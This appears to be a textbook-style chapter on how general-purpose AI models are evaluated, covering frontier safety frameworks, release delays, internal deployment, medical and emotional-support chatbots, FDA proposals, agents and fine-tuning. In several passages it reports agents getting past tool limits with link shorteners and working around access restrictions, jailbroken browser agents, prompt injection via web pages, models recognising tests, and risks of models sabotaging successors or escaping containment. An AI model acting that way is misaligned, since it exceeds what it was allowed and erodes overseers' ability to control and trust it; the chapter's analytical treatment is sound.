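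Developers and regulators have only partial solutions for evaluating a model with no single intended use. Developers test for a few abilities that would be dangerous in almost any use, and leave most other evaluation to whoever builds a product on the model. In August 2026, the FDA suggested testing a model's competence for a role, somewhat as a medical board examines a doctor.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

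If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would need strong protections no matter what most customers used it for. The leading developers therefore set capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do rather than on a particular use, and publish them in documents known as frontier safety frameworks.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), researchers identify the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, and define a "critical capability level" as the minimum capability it would need to do so. They test each new frontier model before its first external release. They also set a lower alert threshold, so that a model doesn't reach the critical level unnoticed between rounds of testing. For example, if the critical level corresponds to a score of 70% on a test of attack planning, and scores have been rising by five points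 a month, an alert at 50% gives Google four months to prepare. If scores start rising by ten points a month, Google has only two months, and should test more often or lower the alert threshold.

A developer who tests the retinal model carelessly will probably underrate it and delay its release, whereas underrating a model's dangerous abilities leads the developer to release it with too little protection. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy's version history that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Google tries to avoid underrating its models by giving them tools and extra computing time during tests. Models that recognise tests, as described earlier, make the problem worse.

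In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so needed more subjective judgements than it would like. A cautious developer can treat a model as having reached a threshold whenever it can't rule that out. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent that July, because the models could possibly help people develop weapons.

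### Three frameworks compared

The table compares version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025). Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards.

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
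| Abilities covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; evading human control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Typical threshold | Help with weapons that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make catastrophic weapons | Meaningful help for novices to create known biological or chemical threats |
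| What becomes due | Security for the weights, plus safeguards and a safety case before external release | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security, with risk reports every three to six months | Safeguards before deployment at the "High" level, and during development too at "Critical" |
| Who decides | An "appropriate governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |

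Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusually precise. A model reaches it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as reached if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, training runs normally become nine times larger in effect each year, so doubling the speed would make them 81 times larger (9 × 9) in one year. Google's equivalent threshold is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and two honest people could easily disagree about whether that has happened.

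Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit unconditionally to following the recommendations. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

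That reasoning is coherent, but it makes the strongest protections depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and Google takes competitors' models into account when it judges misuse risk. If every company measures itself against the others, they can all end up lowering their standards. As a check, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

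### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

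All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The researchers found that companies relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and that it was often unclear who could veto a release. They scored what companies had written down, so a careful company with a vague document would do badly. They also finished before Google and Anthropic published the current versions of their documents, but some of the criticism still applies. Google's version 3.1 requires an "acceptable" level of risk without giving a figure or identifying the body that makes the decision.

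Some of the vagueness may come from the law. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep the promises they publish, but also a reason to promise little. A regulator that set minimum content for the frameworks would remove part of that incentive.

### A release withheld because a safeguard fell short

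On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for legislation to slow the development of the most capable models and described his company's voluntary measures (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company had found that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

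The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve alignment, meaning how well a model follows its developers' intentions and values. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

The paused release shows that a safeguard threshold can delay a product. Anthropic's written policy requires only that its filters be at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", so the company evidently applied a stricter standard. Because that standard isn't in the policy, outsiders can't check when the company has met it. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, although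 one morning's trading is weak evidence about the long-term cost of delay.

A developer can also vary the safeguards by user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes one model released as two products. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has safeguards suited to cybersecurity and life-science work and is open only to approved users. A hospital's security team may need a model that explains how an attack works, but the same explanation could help a criminal. Approving users gives the developer some of the context that a general release lacks, because it then knows roughly who is asking and why.

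### Whether internal use is safer

A company that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer think their strongest models can be safely released. Staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use or stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "[k]eeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

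Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that using a model internally is more dangerous than releasing it to the public. AI companies use their best models to help build the next ones. A model that its developers don't trust enough to release could tamper with its successor's training data, or weaken the barriers meant to contain it. Patel therefore proposes that no model may help build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. He also claims that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build another.

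A company's filters can be too weak for a public release and still leave little risk of misuse by its own staff, because far fewer people have access. Suppose one user in a million is both malicious and skilled enough to get past a model's safeguards. There would be 500 such people among 500 million members of the public, and probably none among 5,000 employees. Google's framework reflects this difference by requiring safeguards against misuse only for external releases.

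Patel is right about models that act against their developers' wishes. That risk depends much less on the number of users than on what the model can access, and inside the company it may have access to training code, safety tests and the weights. Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. Google does require safeguards for "high-risk internal deployments", such as automating AI research, once a model reaches the relevant level.

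annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a less risky version of the waiting period. A developer would register a fingerprint of the model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed time, beginning at ten days and possibly rising to 90. The public would not be exposed to an unsafe model in the meantime, although the developer would also lose the chance to learn from millions of users. Anthropic is trying something narrower. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. Nolan reports that Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90. Fourteen days is long enough to repeat a standard set of tests, but probably too short to find faults that appear only when many agents work together for weeks.

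### Leaving the evaluation to whoever builds the application

Capability thresholds cover catastrophic harms but not ordinary ones, such as a patient getting bad advice about her eyes, so developers leave most evaluation for ordinary harms to the businesses that build on their models. Since October 2025, for example, OpenAI's usage policies have banned tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

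This division of work can succeed. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, built a tool on an OpenAI model that checks clinicians' notes in the background and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI staff took part in the study, so the company has an interest in the result. But Penda did what an application builder should by choosing one task, fitting the tool to its clinicians' work and measuring errors in real visits.

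The builder still lacks some of what it needs, because it usually can't inspect the training data and the supplier may replace the model with a new version. The arrangement fails completely when nobody builds an application. For example, a person who types her symptoms into a general chatbot has no clinic or software company between her and the model's developer.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested that situation in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what condition might explain the symptoms and what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios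 directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important symptoms, as patients often do. The model's replies mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, but about half the time the person did not include it in their final answer. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, and one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

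A developer who required models to name a relevant condition in 90% of cases would have passed these models on average, but the public would have gained nothing measurable. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with language models simulating patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were a poor predictor of the real people's results, so a developer can't easily avoid recruiting humans.

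The models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond with more and better questions. The participants were also acting out scenarios, whereas a person with a real headache knows how it feels but may be frightened. Neither point accounts for the whole gap of 60 percentage points, but a developer would have to repeat the experiment to know how large the gap is now.

The community programme would face the same problem if it offered a chatbot to the 116 people it refers in every 1,000 screened. Doctors might judge 95% of the chatbot's answers correct, but the programme should care more about how many of the 18 people who have the disease go to the hospital. If 60% would go without the chatbot and 50% with it, perhaps because its calm tone reassures them, about two more people in every 1,000 screened would miss treatment despite the accurate answers.

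### Chatbots for emotional support

Many people tell a chatbot about their loneliness or despair, although its developer never sold it as a counsellor. The developer can't leave it to an application builder to evaluate this use. OpenAI began to measure it seriously after the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI wrote down how the model should respond in such conversations, with help from more than 170 mental health professionals, and changed the model behind ChatGPT. It then scored the old and new versions on deliberately difficult cases.

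| Type of conversation | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

The percentages are the shares of responses that met OpenAI's standard. The scores depend on whose judgement the company uses, even though the improvement looks large, because the experts it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. At this scale, a small failure rate also affects many people. If a tenth of those 1.2 million had a conversation as difficult as the test cases, and 9% of them got a response that didn't meet the standard, that would be almost 11,000 people a week.

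The length of the conversation also matters. In August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Figures Anthropic published in December 2025 suggest how large the effect can be. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that indicated a risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of longer simulated conversations. When it took over real conversations from older models, which had handled some of them badly, the figure was about 70%. The older Opus 4.1 scored about the same on single messages, but only 56% in the simulated conversations and 36% in the real ones. Nearly all the difference between the two models would therefore have been missed if the pass mark had been based only on single messages.

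Besides retraining, OpenAI in 2025 added reminders to take a break, sent some sensitive conversations to a more careful model and introduced parental controls. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages so that it could apply stricter rules to teenagers, and in February it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT over the objections of users who had grown attached to it.

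All these scores describe replies and don't show whether people feel better or worse after months of use, which is harder to measure. In a four-week trial with 981 people, run by MIT and OpenAI researchers, those who used ChatGPT more each day also reported more loneliness and more dependence on it. The researchers assigned participants to different types of conversation but not to different amounts of use, so lonely people may have used it more because they were already lonely. A developer that wants a threshold for this use has to decide whether to base it on the quality of the replies or on their effect on users' lives. The thresholds published so far cover only the replies.

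### Testing competence for a role

No medical device on the American market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might evaluate such devices. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes the approach as competency-based.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper grades risk on two axes. One is how strongly the software directs people towards an action, or whether it takes the action itself. The other is what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. On these axes, a chatbot in the community programme could perform tasks with different levels of risk on the same day.

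| Task | Direction or autonomy | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what diabetic eye disease is | Low | Mild confusion |
| Move appointments on its own | High | Usually a wasted journey |
| Advise a patient with sudden blurred vision whether to go to hospital | Fairly high | Possible loss of sight |
| Cancel referrals that it considers unnecessary | Very high | Possible loss of sight, which nobody may notice for months |

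This grading solves part of the original difficulty, because a manufacturer can set a threshold for each role without predicting every question a patient might ask.

The evaluation would have two stages, which AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* lists as non-clinical benchmarking and clinical confirmation. For the third task in the table, a manufacturer might first test the model on 1,000 written cases, then check its advice with real patients while a nurse makes the decisions. Bean's experiment strongly supports including the second stage, because its models did very well at naming conditions in written cases but failed to help the people who used them.

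Role-based testing is also less reliable for language models than for doctors, because models have less predictable combinations of strengths and weaknesses. An examiner can assume that a doctor who diagnoses rare diseases will also notice that a patient has stopped replying. Designers of a benchmark for models can't make such assumptions, so they have to include simple tasks that nobody would bother to test in a person, and they have to guess which ones.

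The FDA is also considering letting the developer of a foundation model file technical details with the agency, which could consult them when reviewing devices built on that model. Device makers already use similar "master files" for confidential information about materials and components. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. The file would give application builders some of the assurance they now lack without requiring the model's developer to share confidential details with them. But it would need updating whenever the developer changed the model.

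After release, the programme would monitor riskier uses more closely, because tests can cover only a tiny share of the conversations a model might have. For moving appointments, it could count complaints. For advice about blurred vision, it might have a nurse read a random sample of conversations each week and telephone some of the patients.

Device makers have practical reasons to object to parts of this. Clinical confirmation for every role could cost a small company more than developing the product, and monitoring conversations means somebody reads what patients wrote in confidence. A supplier's update could suddenly invalidate a device maker's evidence. MedTech Dive reports that companies are waiting to see how the agency will have them evaluate such devices and show that the devices keep working.

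Any change in FDA policy may take a long time. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. It also doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

### When a chat model gets tools

A chat model produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails, running programs or filling in web forms. The same model may be used in both ways, but several assumptions behind the evidence gathered for chat no longer hold when it acts as an agent.

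When a model acts as an agent, nobody reads each output before it takes effect. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of including at least one. Agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so in practice the number of irreversible steps matters most. An agent also reads web pages and emails written by strangers, which may contain instructions designed to take control of it. A test in which all the instructions come from the user will not measure this risk.

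Even a model that refuses harmful requests in chat may attempt them when it is used as an agent. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (2024), Kumar and colleagues gave models control of a web browser and asked them to do 100 harmful tasks. Models that refused such requests in chat often attempted them in the browser. When people reworded the requests to get around the safeguards, an agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks, and one based on o1-preview attempted 63. Developers have since trained their models for agent work, so current figures are probably lower, but a high refusal rate in chat was clearly not evidence that the same model would refuse as an agent.

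More recent agents have caused trouble without anyone asking them to do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic found that the effects were minimal. The link-shortening case illustrates how a fixed limit can fail when it checks only the address an agent requests and not where that address leads.

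Adding tools should therefore count as a new use, with its own thresholds and safeguards. For an agent that books hospital appointments, the programme might allow one wrong booking in 200 but no cancelled referrals. It could enforce the second limit by not giving the agent permission to cancel anything, which is far more reliable than instructing it not to. It could also have staff approve any message to more than ten patients, and keep a log that lets them reverse a day's bookings.

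Google tests models with tools before release, which catches some of these problems early. But it can't test a tool that another company invents after the release, so the company that connects the tool to the model has to test the two together.

### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small collection of examples. If a company fine-tunes a general model on 50,000 ophthalmology letters, someone has to decide whether the result is still the original developer's model.

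The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and, for the most powerful ones, assessing systemic risks. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission proposed that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, for instance documenting the new training data. If the company can't find out how much computing power the original took, it instead uses a third of the Act's threshold, which is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other.

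Very little fine-tuning comes near this level. Training takes roughly six operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token, or word fragment, of text. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens,

original training ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

If the ophthalmology letters come to 100 million tokens, fine-tuning takes about 4.2 × 10^19 operations. The threshold is a third of the operations used to train the original model, or 2.1 × 10^24, so the company could use 50,000 times as much text before it became a provider. The Commission expected few modifications to reach that threshold at first.

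The test is easy to apply and spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but the computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuning used far too little computing power to make anyone a provider under the guidelines.

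The high-risk rules may still apply when the model becomes part of a particular product. A company that turns a fine-tuned model into a medical device has to meet the requirements for that device, however little computing power it used. If it offers the same model as a general assistant, it may have no such duty, and the original developer's safety tests no longer describe the fine-tuned model. It should repeat those tests after fine-tuning, including the ones on subjects its fine-tuning examples didn't cover.
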